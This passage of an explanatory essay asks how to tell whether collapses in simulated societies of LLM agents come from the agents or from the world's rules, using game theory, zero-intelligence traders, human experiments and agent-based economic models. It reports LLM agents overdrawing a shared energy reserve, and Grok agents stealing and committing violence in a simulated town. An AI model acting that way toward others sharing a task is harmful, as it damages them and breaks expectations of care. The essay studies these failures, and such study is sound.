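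But suppose each fisher expects the others to empty the lake this round. Restraint would then save nothing, so each takes a share of 20 and the lake is emptied, which is also an equilibrium. With γ = 0.95, each fisher gets 200 from conservation but only 20 from emptying the lake. The price of anarchy compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, so it is 10, even though selfish fishers in the best equilibrium do as well as a planner could. A claim that "selfish agents would have survived" is incomplete without saying which equilibrium they were in.

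Selfish use of a resource need not destroy it. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled rivals whose catches all affect the fish population they depend on. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied the equilibria of such games when players respond only to the current stock. They found that players don't always overuse the resource, and may even underuse it, but always end up with less than they could have had. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018), in *Harvesting the Commons*, found that an unmanaged resource escapes destruction when its users are few relative to the cost of harvesting.

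Other models have many equilibria. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a game over a productive resource can have infinitely many. All of them eventually lead to overuse, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough players, harvesting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium.

Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, found something similar in a model where the leaders of several populations each choose how fast to extract from a shared resource. If the others already extract more than the resource can restore, no single leader can save it by cutting back, so there are infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is depleted. In exactly one equilibrium, the resource survives and all the leaders extract at the same rate.

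Threats can help selfish agents reach a good equilibrium, as in the example of the five fishers. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, showed that threats can make the players of Levhari and Mirman's game better off, though repeated or severe cheating limits the gains. These threats also require players to be able to detect cheating.

### An energy reserve that its users drained

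*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) calculates both benchmarks for a society of language model agents and compares them with what the agents did. Four agents each run a household that produces and uses electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night, though it can switch off up to 3 of those. It can store energy in its own battery, but in a typical round it is still 2.75 kWh short, so the four together are 11 kWh short. They can draw the difference from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. If the reserve runs short, all four get the same fraction of what they asked for, and expensive grid power covers the rest.

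The agents can't talk, trade, make rules or see one another's withdrawals. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own electricity supply going "for as long as the run lasts". It also includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. A run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this. All four agents in a run use the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

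The reserve refills each day by a logistic rule, which biologists use for animal populations. If it holds *S* out of a capacity *K*, it gains:

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

Here *r* sets how fast the reserve recovers. The reserve gains nothing when it is empty, because there is nothing to grow from, or when it is full, because there is no room. It gains the most at half capacity, *rK*/4 a day. Below half capacity, taking more today also reduces tomorrow's gain. In the harshest of the four main conditions, where *r* is 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.17 kWh in a day, one of 15 kWh gains 6.9 and one of 6 kWh gains 3.3.

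Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only *r*, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak refill. Each model played ten runs in each condition. They scored each run by its "reserve gap", the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half capacity. A gap of zero means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity. The last column shows the selfish benchmark with γ = 0.90.

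| Demand ÷ peak refill | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Selfish, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |

All three models maintained the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed, and overdrew it when it couldn't. At 1.2, requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.04 times the peak refill for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini, or 1.21 across the three. The average reserve fell below half capacity between the fifth and seventh rounds, and the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The same agents then had to buy expensive grid power, more than nine tenths of it in the second half of the run.

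All of this was avoidable. To hold the reserve at half capacity in the harshest condition, the four households had to give up a total of 1.83 kWh a night. That is about 0.46 kWh each, and each could switch off up to 3 kWh. If they instead drew all they needed, the reserve would last nine nights, and each household would then be short by 2.75 kWh every night. That shortfall is six times as large as the nightly sacrifice needed to conserve, but it starts nine nights later. Ignoring wear on the reserve and any attempt to rebuild it, a planner with discount factor γ should conserve whenever γ⁹ is more than 1/6, or γ is above about 0.82.

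A selfish household needs more patience than that, because it bears the whole loss from its own restraint and shares the benefit with three others. In the study's calculations, the selfish benchmark drains the reserve at γ = 0.90, drains it less as γ rises, and sustains it fully in all conditions from γ = 0.94. At 0.95, the study's main setting, both benchmarks sustain the reserve, so the case belongs in the last row of the decision table, where the agents themselves are the suspected cause.

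Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the populations behave like "impatient optimisers". In the two scarce conditions, GPT's results fall between those of selfish agents with discount factors (γ) of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's near 0.90. They add that this describes the reserve's path and doesn't measure a discount factor inside the models.

One of the paper's checks, which raised both demand and the speed of recovery to keep the ratio at 1.2, suggests that impatience isn't the whole story. Restraint pays off sooner when a reserve recovers quickly, so impatient optimisers should drain it less. The selfish benchmark at γ = 0.90 does have a much smaller gap in this check, at 0.193. But the models' gaps grew to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok, which would not have happened if the agents had a fixed degree of impatience. The models seem more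 like agents that ask for what they need tonight without working out how the reserve will respond.

More reasoning cut Gemini's gap in the harshest condition from 0.455 to 0.102, but it made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

The harness may be partly to blame. Each agent saw the current reserve and its expected refill but no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't see that the level had been falling. This handicapped the agents but doesn't fully excuse them, because the benchmark agents follow fixed policies that also ignore history. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also can't rule out a failure to coordinate. An agent that understood the reserve perfectly might still have drawn heavily if it expected the other three to empty it.

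Bad values are a weaker explanation here. To save the reserve, the agents needed to care only about their own supply a few simulated weeks ahead, not about one another. The prompt told them to keep that supply going but didn't tell them to preserve the reserve.

### What the benchmarks take for granted

Every benchmark assumes particular goals for the agents. The energy study counts a kilowatt-hour of grid power as twice as bad as one that a household switches off, although this weighting isn't in the prompt. The weighting hardly affects whether a planner should conserve, because it applies equally to the small shortage now and the large one later. In Emergence World, by contrast, a planner who cared only about keeping ten agents alive would run the town very differently from one who also wanted them to "explore" and "find fulfillment", both of which are in their prompt.

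The time horizon can matter just as much. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had language models write strategies for 20-round games, including one about a shared resource, and scored each group on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In the resource game, the best possible group conserves for 19 rounds and takes everything in the last, collecting 10.5 times the full stock. A group that conserves to the very end collects 10 times the stock, while one that takes everything immediately collects it once. The group that conserves throughout therefore scores (10 − 1)/(10.5 − 1), or about 0.95, because it leaves a healthy resource behind.

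By the same logic, an empty reserve at the end of the energy study would not by itself be a sign of failure. A planner who knew that the run lasted 24 rounds would conserve for about 15 and draw in full for the last nine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated their benchmarks for an endless run, but the agents didn't know when theirs would end, and they were already overdrawing by the seventh round, when even that planner would still be conserving.

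The selfish benchmark also depends on how widely the study searched for equilibria. Its imaginary households always contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions, so they can't punish a neighbour or cut back when the reserve runs low. The calculation stops once no household can find a change that improves its result by more than about 5%. A wider search might find other equilibria, including some that drain the reserve at γ = 0.95.

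Even if the agents did cause a collapse, changing them may not be the only way to prevent it. The study's agents failed where far-sighted selfish ones would have managed, but an institution might still have saved them. In the harshest condition, a rule limiting each household to a quarter of that day's refill would stop the reserve from shrinking, apart from wear, however little the households cared about the future. This limit would be safer than a fixed allowance of 2.29 kWh, a quarter of the peak refill. With a fixed allowance, a single bad day that pushed the reserve below half capacity would shrink the next refill, and full withdrawals would then run the reserve down further each night. The study didn't test any such rule.

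## Run the same world with simple programs and with people

The planner and selfish benchmarks describe imaginary agents that never misread a rule or act in anger. A more direct check is to run the same world again with simple programs or ordinary people in place of the AI agents. If those societies also collapse, the original collapse is weak evidence about the AI agents' values. If they survive, the AI agents' conduct becomes the more likely explanation, though the problem could still be their planning rather than their values.

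Programs that act at random have no motives, so any order in their society must come from the rules. People bring both motives and a lifetime of practice at getting along with others. Economists have long paid people to make decisions in small artificial economies, including some in which nothing prevents theft.

### Traders that bid at random

In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and two traders make a deal when a bid meets an asking price. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in such a market with "zero-intelligence" programs, which named random prices and neither learned nor tried to make money.

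They ran these programs with and without a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs. They then measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the most they could have gained. The programs came close to 100% efficiency with the constraint, about as high as human traders in the same markets, and did clearly worse without it. Ladley's review of this research describes the human traders as graduate students of business, so they were not novices.

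A small example shows why the constraint helps so much. Three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can supply one each at a cost of 2, 5 and 9. The largest possible total gain is 11, reached when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers and the others stay out. Suppose that buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, name random prices up to 10 and trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Without the constraint, all six eventually trade. The buyers receive items worth 22 that cost 16 to supply, a gain of 6, so efficiency is 55%. With the constraint, the average gain is about 10.1, so efficiency is 92%.

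The constraint still allows some wasteful trades. The buyer who values the item at 10 can buy from the seller whose cost is 9, which keeps out a cheaper seller. But those two agree in only one meeting in 20, because both must name a price between 9 and 10. The same buyer and the cheapest seller agree in eight meetings in 20.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. So an orderly market in an AI town is poor evidence that its agents are sensible or kind.

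Prices matter in a market as well as efficiency. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose three buyers would each pay up to 10 for an item and six sellers could each supply one for 2. Competition between sellers should push the price down to about 2. If random traders meet in pairs as before and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is 6. All three buyers still get an item, so the market is perfectly efficient, but half the gain goes to sellers who should have received almost none of it. In a town where agents need money to stay alive, that difference could determine which agents starve.

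*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original experiment and found that its result also depends crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. Anyone who applies the method to an AI town should therefore use the town's actual code, because a simplified copy might omit a rule that affects the outcome.

The same test works on a fishery. Suppose five programs fish GovSim's 100-ton lake, and each takes a random amount between 0 and 20 tons a month. Together they take 50 tons on average, which is exactly the sustainable catch, but they take more in about half the months. After one month of 60 tons, continuing to catch the average 50 tons a month would empty the lake, just as the fixed quota did after a bad winter. If LLM agents emptied this lake, we wouldn't need greed to explain it.

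If a rule limits each program to a tenth of the fish in the lake, the five together can take at most half. The remaining fish double, so the stock can't shrink. The programs are as simple as before and catch much less than they could, but they can no longer wipe out the fish.

### Segregation that nobody asked for

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model shows that the pattern of a whole society need not match what any member wants. Unlike random programs, its simulated households have preferences, though mild ones. Households of two kinds live on a grid, and each moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if each wants only about a third of its neighbours to match, the households tend to sort themselves into largely separate areas.

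A version with two apartment buildings shows how this can happen. The first has four red households and six blue ones, and the second has six red and four blue. A household leaves if its own kind falls below a third of the building. Everyone is content, since even the minorities make up 40%. Then one red household in the first building swaps homes with a blue household in the second, because both have found new jobs. The minority in each building is now three households, or 30%, so all six want to leave. They swap, and the buildings are completely segregated.

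All 20 households had been content in a mixed building, but an investigator who saw only the final arrangement might conclude that they refused to live near the other kind. A log of every move wouldn't correct the mistake, because most moves were towards a household's own kind. It would help to put the households back in the original arrangement and see whether anyone moved. An investigator could make the same mistake about an AI town that splits into two hostile camps, since mild wariness on both sides could be enough to divide it.

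### People in a world without police

Bart Wilson, an experimental economist at Chapman University, has studied a world in which theft carries no penalty. He describes it in the podcast interview *Property Species*. Undergraduates control virtual households, produce red and blue items in a field, and earn money by moving them into a house. Those who discover that they can also move items to one another's houses, and begin to trade, can earn three times as much.

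Wilson and his colleagues then made one change, letting participants also take items from other people's houses. Every session began with widespread theft and poverty. As Wilson recalls it, participants established rules about who owned what in only about one session in six or eight.

If ordinary students fail in at least five sessions out of six, even a population certain to fail would do so at most 1.2 times as often. A single collapse in an AI society is therefore almost no evidence that its members are worse than the students. If students failed only one time in ten, a population certain to fail would do so ten times as often, and a single collapse would deserve much more attention.

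Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, examined what the successful groups in such an economy did. Their members organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and then kept to it. No outside authority enforced the rules. The experimenters also gave some groups optional ways to protect their goods, which tended to make outcomes worse. In the interview, Wilson suggests this is because tools for shunning thieves can lead people to close themselves off, which stops trade as well as theft.

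In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson ran an experiment in which participants could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or defend themselves. Some participants could also form protective groups and pool their resources, but the groups didn't increase cooperation and may have encouraged conflict. So if people fail in a lawless world, it doesn't follow that adding just any institution would have helped.

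However, people who steal at first may later cooperate. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let participants give resources, try to take them or resist an attempt, at a cost to both sides. Participants had good and bad periods at different times, so each could help another through a shortage. Many began by taking but over time shifted to taking turns giving and receiving, which the instructions had not suggested. If the experiment had stopped early, it would have recorded mainly taking.

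The theft tool in Emergence World is closer to Wilson's version, because the thief gets the credits and runs home. But agents in Emergence World also have lasting memories, a public record of who did what and up to 15 days to learn, which might help people settle down. It isn't obvious which of these experiments better predicts how people would fare there.

### When people invent what the programs lacked

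Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, ran the substitution test with both simple programs and people in an economy with free theft. His programs returned good or bad treatment in kind and learned by trial and error, keeping small changes that raised their earnings. He first adjusted them until they behaved like people in a version of the economy where property was protected. He then removed the protection and used the programs to predict what people would do.

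The prediction failed. In five of six sessions, people invented "mutual taking", in which two participants let each other take goods, turning theft into a form of trade. The agents had no such convention available until Kimbrough gave it to them. They then adopted it and again behaved like the people.

The economy's rules made widespread theft likely only for agents that couldn't think of a way around it. If Kimbrough had run only the simple programs, he might have concluded that the rules made it inevitable. A collapse among simple programs can therefore show that values aren't needed to explain an outcome, but it can't show that better agents would also have failed.

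Five successes in six is also far better than the one in six or eight that Wilson recalls, although both experiments involved people in an economy with free theft. How people behave evidently depends on the details of the world, so human results from one theft experiment can't replace a test with people in the actual AI town.

### The same students with and without punishment

The experiments so far compare different groups of people. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put the same people in two versions of a world, only one of which let them punish each other. They divided 112 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. In each of ten periods, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including the contributor.

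For each token contributed, the contributor gets back 0.4 and the group gets 1.6 in total. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

In the second version, students saw what each member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. The first point cost the punisher one token, and assigning ten points to one person cost 30. Fully rational and selfish students would never pay to punish, so nobody would fear punishment and the benchmark for contributions is zero, as in the first version.

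Some students stayed with the same group for all ten periods, while others changed groups each time. Fehr and Gächter's longer working version (1999) gives the average contributions, out of a possible 20:

| Groups | Could students punish? | Average over ten periods | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

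Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, whether a session began with punishment or without it. In one fixed group, all four students contributed nothing in the last period without punishment and all 20 tokens in the last period with it. A stranger who saw only one of those periods would call them selfish or generous depending on which it was, but their values are unlikely to have changed so much within a two-hour session.

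A light penalty was enough to make free riding unprofitable. If three full contributors each spend one token to give a lone free rider one punishment point, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Students were often much harsher. In the fixed groups, those who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average.

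People ordinarily cooperate less over time when there is no punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey by Fehr and Schmidt of 12 experiments without punishment, in which people typically contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens at first. By the final period, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. LLM agents that start out generous and become selfish in a simulation without punishment are therefore behaving much as people do, and that pattern alone is not enough evidence of a defect in the model.

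The punishment option worked only because enough students were willing to use it. They paid to punish people they might never meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders and a dislike of being the "sucker". A population without that anger might not use the option. The experiment shows that a missing institution can make decent people look selfish, but not that adding the institution would help every population that lacks it.

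### Talk, sanctions and the society people come from

Emergence World's agents could both talk to and hit one another, so a fair human comparison has to separate the effects of the two. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, did this in experiments on common-pool resources. Some groups could only communicate, either once or repeatedly, some could only sanction one another repeatedly, and others could communicate once and then sanction repeatedly. They concluded that self-governance is possible without an outside enforcer. *Covenants With and Without a Sword: Self-Enforcement is Possible*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that real fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly managed to monitor each other and punish those who break their commitments.

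These people stayed in the same groups for an unknown number of periods and could build reputations. Fehr and Gächter note that this gave even selfish participants a reason to cooperate and punish, and they designed their own experiment to remove that reason. An AI town whose agents remember one another for 15 days is closer to Ostrom's conditions. GovSim's agents, who discuss their catches but can't fine anyone, resemble the groups that could only talk, so comparing them with people who had sanctions would make the models look worse than they are.

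The choice of people matters too, because the same rule can support cooperation in one population and discourage it in another. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied costly punishment among students in many cities in 2008. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to benefit one another. In other cities, including Muscat, people also punished generous contributors, which economists call antisocial punishment. Even in Zurich, Fehr and Gächter found that participants punished some people who gave more than average, though much less than they punished free riders.

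*Security of Property as a Public Good*, an experiment on theft and protection in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States, found that property was more secure under some institutions than others. Participants from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were also more likely to abstain from theft at first. If a developer compared an AI town with students from a single university, the result would therefore also depend on the habits of people at that university.

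Experience within the experiment can have similar effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson gave participants different histories before asking them to develop trade between three villages. Those who had lived with unenforced property rights found it harder to specialise and trade over long distances. In a fair rerun, new occupants should therefore start from the same conditions as the original agents, because ten people who inherited Grok's town after two days of fighting would face a harder task.

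### How to run the test on an AI town

Emergence AI's published comparison used language models in all five towns and included no random programs or people. The energy study's benchmark households are closer to such a baseline, but they show what capable selfish agents would do, not what the rules achieve by themselves.

A program that picks tools at random gives a rough baseline for crime in Emergence World. If punching, theft, arson and intimidation each have one of the town's 120 or so tools, the program would choose one of the four about 3.3% of the time. Successful crimes would be rarer, since a punch, for example, needs someone within reach. Grok's agents broke the rules more often in their own town (4.6%), so choosing tools at random doesn't explain their crimes.

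Survival is harder to compare, because completely random programs would fail for uninteresting reasons. They would often forget to recharge, and they couldn't write the pitches that earn grants. They would also govern badly. If the proposer voted in favour and the other nine agents tossed coins, about a quarter of all proposals, including those to remove someone, would get the necessary seven votes.

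A more useful program would follow a minimal routine, which would serve the same purpose as the budget constraint in the auction. When its energy ran low, it would go home and buy more if it had credits. It would submit a standard pitch with a link to some completed task, and choose everything else at random. Other versions could leave out theft and violence, or respond to a theft with a theft. If programs with the basic routine outlived GPT-5-mini's largely law-abiding agents, poor planning would be a likely explanation for the agents' failure, because the routine contains hardly any planning.

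The human version needs ten people who use the same tools, see the same text and keep the same records as the AI agents. The experimenters would pay them for each day their characters survived, since the participants face no real risk of starving. Some groups should receive the original role descriptions and others neutral ones. If people fight only when given the original descriptions, the prompts are a likely cause.

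A full run would take 150 person-days, so most researchers would do better to start with a small world such as Rehm's lake, where five people could finish twelve rounds in an afternoon. They would need several AI runs and several human runs, but not necessarily many. For example, all five AI runs might collapse while all five human runs survive. If the type of occupant didn't matter, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

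Suppose the AI society has collapsed. The results for the other occupants would then suggest where to look next:

| Programs with a survival routine | People | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Survive | Something specific to the AI agents or their prompts |
| Collapse | Survive | The AI agents lacked judgment, norms or an institution that people supplied |
| Survive | Collapse | The rules reward harm, and purposeful occupants respond to the reward |
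| Collapse | Collapse | The world was too harsh, or lacked an institution that neither could supply |

The second row is the easiest to misread, because people bring norms from outside. Wilson's instructions avoided moral language and described only how items moved on the screen. Participants supplied the moral language themselves, though nobody had told them that the goods belonged to anyone. In a chat printed in *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023), one player proposes producing different colours and splitting them, and the other replies that they had been doing that until "u started stealing". If people survive in an AI town because they arrive with an idea of property, the town may still lack an institution. The researchers should look at what the survivors built before blaming the AI agents' values.

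The last row has a weakness too, because two populations can reach the same end for different reasons. People may empty a lake because they don't trust each other, and AI agents because they don't realise how slowly the fish stock recovers, yet the recorded decline could be identical. Having every occupant privately predict, before each round, how many fish the lake will hold in the next would help to distinguish these causes. Distrustful people would predict the decline accurately and overfish anyway, while agents that misunderstood the lake would fail to predict it.

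## What stabilizers do in agent-based economic models

If people and simple programs both fail in a world that could have supported them, an institution is probably missing, but their failure doesn't show which one. Economists who simulate whole economies address this problem with ablation, which means rerunning the simulation with one component removed or added and everything else unchanged. For example, they might remove unemployment benefits and see whether the economy still works. The households and firms in these models usually follow short, fixed rules, such as planning to produce as much as customers wanted last month. Because these rules don't change between runs, the agents can't become greedier or less competent, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the institution.

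### Feedback, buffers and the corridor

Many stabilizers work by negative feedback, which counteracts a disturbance. When a bad winter reduces the fish in a lake, for example, fishers cut their catch and the stock recovers. Positive feedback makes a disturbance grow. When one agent loses its income and stops spending, its neighbours earn less and cut their own spending too.

Suppose an agent that loses 1 credit of income spends *c* credits less, and whatever it would have spent was someone else's income. The total loss of income across the town is then:

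1 + *c* + *c*² + *c*³ + … = 1/(1 − *c*)

Agents with savings might cut their spending by only 0.2 credits for each credit they lose (*c* = 0.2), so an initial loss of 1 credit becomes a total loss of 1.25. If they have no savings and *c* is 0.9, the total is 10, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions produces a very large change in the outcome.

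Savings are a buffer, a stock that absorbs a disturbance before it can spread. Leijonhufvud (2009), in *Limits to the equilibrating capabilities of market systems*, argues that strong positive feedback should appear only when such buffers are empty or not working. This is the basis of his 1973 "corridor hypothesis". Inside the corridor, an economy absorbs shocks and returns to working order. If a large shock pushes it outside, positive feedback dominates and the economy may not recover without help. Groth (1993) defines a corridor more formally as a limited neighbourhood of stability around a steady state. An AI town could likewise run smoothly for ten days and collapse on the eleventh, even though its agents had not changed.

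One of Leijonhufvud's examples is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Funds with automatic programs to limit their losses sold stock-index futures, and the selling spread to the New York Stock Exchange. Dealers there normally kept trading orderly by buying shares when others wanted to sell, but they had too little capital to absorb so many orders.

A buffer can also fail while it still holds reserves. When Argentina was close to hyperinflation in the late 1980s, some shopkeepers in Buenos Aires closed their doors and put up signs reading "Closed for the lack of prices". They had goods to sell but didn't know what it would cost to replace them. An investigator should therefore check both how much a reserve held and whether agents could and did use it. In Rehm's fishery, for instance, the treasury paid out only if the agents passed a law.

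### How much a shared reserve can do

A small example shows how much difference a reserve can make. Each agent needs 1 credit a day and earns either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its savings rise or fall by 1 each day. It starts with 3 credits and dies if its savings reach zero. Agents in Emergence World also start with 3 credits, but the other numbers are invented, and the example does not model any published town.

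Over 15 days there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely sequences of good and bad days. If an agent could go into debt and carry on, it would end at zero or below in the 9,949 sequences with at most six good days. The full count of fatal sequences also includes those in which the agent reaches zero and then recovers.

The reflection principle counts them. Take any sequence that touches zero and ends above it, and swap good and bad days after the first touch. The new sequence ends exactly as far below zero as the old one ended above. Every recovery therefore has one mirror image that ends in debt, and there are 4,944 sequences that end in debt (those with at most five good days). The chance of running out is:

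(9,949 + 4,944) ÷ 32,768 = 45%

An agent that starts with 10 credits ends in debt only if it has at most two good days, which happens in 121 of the 32,768 possible sequences. Another 121 sequences, the mirror images of these from the day the balance first reaches zero, run out of credits but end above zero. The agent's chance of running out is therefore 242 ÷ 32,768, or 0.7%.

Now suppose ten agents pool their 3 credits each, pay all their earnings into the pool and draw what they need. If their luck is independent, one agent's good day usually offsets another's bad one. The pool has a 0.9% chance of ending the 15 days at zero or below. Its chance of being at zero or below on at least one evening is slightly higher, at roughly 1%. Applying the reflection principle to all 150 agent-days overestimates this chance at 1.5%, because it includes pools that touch zero partway through a day and recover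 by evening.

| Reserve | Total credits | Chance that all ten agents survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 each, kept separately | 30 | 0.2% |
| 10 each, kept separately | 100 | 93% |
| 3 each, pooled | 30 | About 99% |

The agents in the first and third rows have the same values, skill, income and total savings. In the town in the first row, four or five of the ten agents would typically die, and an observer might well blame their character.

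Pooling helps much less when everyone has bad luck at the same time. If all ten agents had their good and bad days together, the pool would rise or fall by 10 a day and run out in 45% of runs, leaving all ten with nothing. Pooling also doesn't create income. On average, these agents earn only what they need, so over 150 days the pool would run out a little over 40% of the time even if their luck were independent.

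### An economy without unemployment benefits

*Schumpeter meeting Keynes* (Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini, 2010) makes a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In its model, 50 firms make machines and 200 others use them to produce consumer goods. The machine makers spend 4% of their previous sales on research, which sometimes leads to better machines. The other firms plan production based on their demand in the previous period. Workers spend everything they receive, and the government collects taxes and pays benefits to the unemployed.

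Dosi and colleagues kept the firms' rules the same and changed the tax rate and benefit together. The table shows averages over 100 runs of each version.

| Tax rate | Benefit as a share of the wage | Growth per period | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 88.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.54% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.52% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 100% | 2.52% | 5.5% |

Without unemployment benefits, a worker who loses a job stops spending, so firms sell less and need fewer workers. With a benefit of 40% of the wage, each lost job removes only 60% of a wage from spending. Machine makers with lower sales also spend less on research and innovate less. Output doubles about every 28 periods with the 40% benefit, but would take about 200 periods to double without any benefit.

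Even the weakest policy, a 20% benefit, cuts unemployment by 69 percentage points, while raising the benefit to 100% cuts it by only another 14. A researcher who compared only moderate benefits with generous ones would find no real effect on growth and could miss how much the economy depended on having some benefit.

When Dosi and colleagues gave firms richer technological opportunities and more ability to find innovations, but left out taxes and benefits, unemployment still averaged 78.6%. More sophisticated forecasts of demand made no significant difference to growth or stability. If the firms had been AI agents, an investigator might have spent months improving their planning without preventing the collapse.

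The size of the effect partly reflects how the model is built. Its workers have no savings, so benefits are their only buffer when they lose a job, whereas real people can also draw on savings or family. Dosi and colleagues describe the unemployment in the version without fiscal policy as "utterly unrealistic". The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because it held even when they let wages fall in response to unemployment, which might have been expected to help the economy correct itself.

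### Banks and the worst runs

*Banks, Market Organization, and Macroeconomic Performance* (Ashraf, Gershman and Howitt, 2017) models an economy in which people work for one shop and buy from others, and every shop has fixed costs. When a shop fails, its workers lose their income and spend less, which can cause other shops to fail. New shops can stop this chain, but their owners need money to open them.

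Banks can help stabilize an economy by lending to new shop owners and struggling shops. They can also spread damage, because a failed shop may leave its bank with bad loans and less able to lend to others, an effect economists call a financial accelerator. To find out which effect was stronger, Ashraf and colleagues set every customer's credit limit to zero and changed nothing else. They simulated 60 years 10,000 times and analysed the last 40 years of each run.

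| | Unemployment in the median run | Average unemployment in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|
| With banks | 5.9% | 11% |
| Without banks | 11% | 29% |

Banks reduced unemployment by about 5 percentage points in a typical run and by 18 in the worst tenth of runs. A test with only a handful of runs could therefore seriously underestimate a stabilizer's effect, because it would probably include few of the bad runs where the stabilizer matters most.

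Even with banks, output fell to zero in 20 of the 10,000 runs. All these economies had the same rules, institutions and starting position, so only chance separated the 20 from the rest. At that rate, a researcher needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. A few successful runs of an AI town therefore can't rule out a rare collapse.

Ashraf and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by forcing one shop to fail at the start of year 20 and comparing the results with the same simulations without the failure. When the economy had banks, it lost less output and more new shops opened in response to the failure. This is a good way to test a proposed stabilizer in any simulated society, because the researcher controls the shock and doesn't have to wait for a crisis.

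### Economies that tip

*Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2013) looks for the conditions that separate a healthy economy from a collapsed one. It begins with an existing model in which firms borrow when they can't afford to pay wages. Unemployment stayed low when the baseline interest rate was below 2.1%, but eventually jumped to 100% when the rate was higher.

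Expensive loans discourage indebted firms from hiring but not from firing. Gualdi and colleagues built a simpler model to see whether this imbalance was enough to cause the collapse. When customers want more than a firm produces, the firm hires enough workers to close a fraction *η*₊ of the gap. When it produces too much, it fires enough workers to remove a fraction *η*₋ of the excess.

Suppose demand is 10 units above a firm's production in one month, and later 10 units below it. With *η*₊ = 0.5 and *η*₋ = 0.3, the firm hires five workers and then fires three. If the two values of *η* are swapped, it hires three and fires five. If many firms fire more workers than they hire, employment falls, households have less to spend, and demand falls too.

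The economy tips when the ratio *η*₊/*η*₋ drops below a critical value. For small price changes, Gualdi and colleagues calculate this as approximately:

*R* = 1 − *γ*(2 + *β*)² ÷ 2(1 + *β*)

Here *γ* is the size of firms' price adjustments and *β* measures how strongly customers prefer low prices. With *γ* = 0.1 and *β* = 2, the critical value is about 0.73. In the simulations with these settings, a ratio of 5/3 led to full employment and a ratio of 3/5 led to full unemployment.

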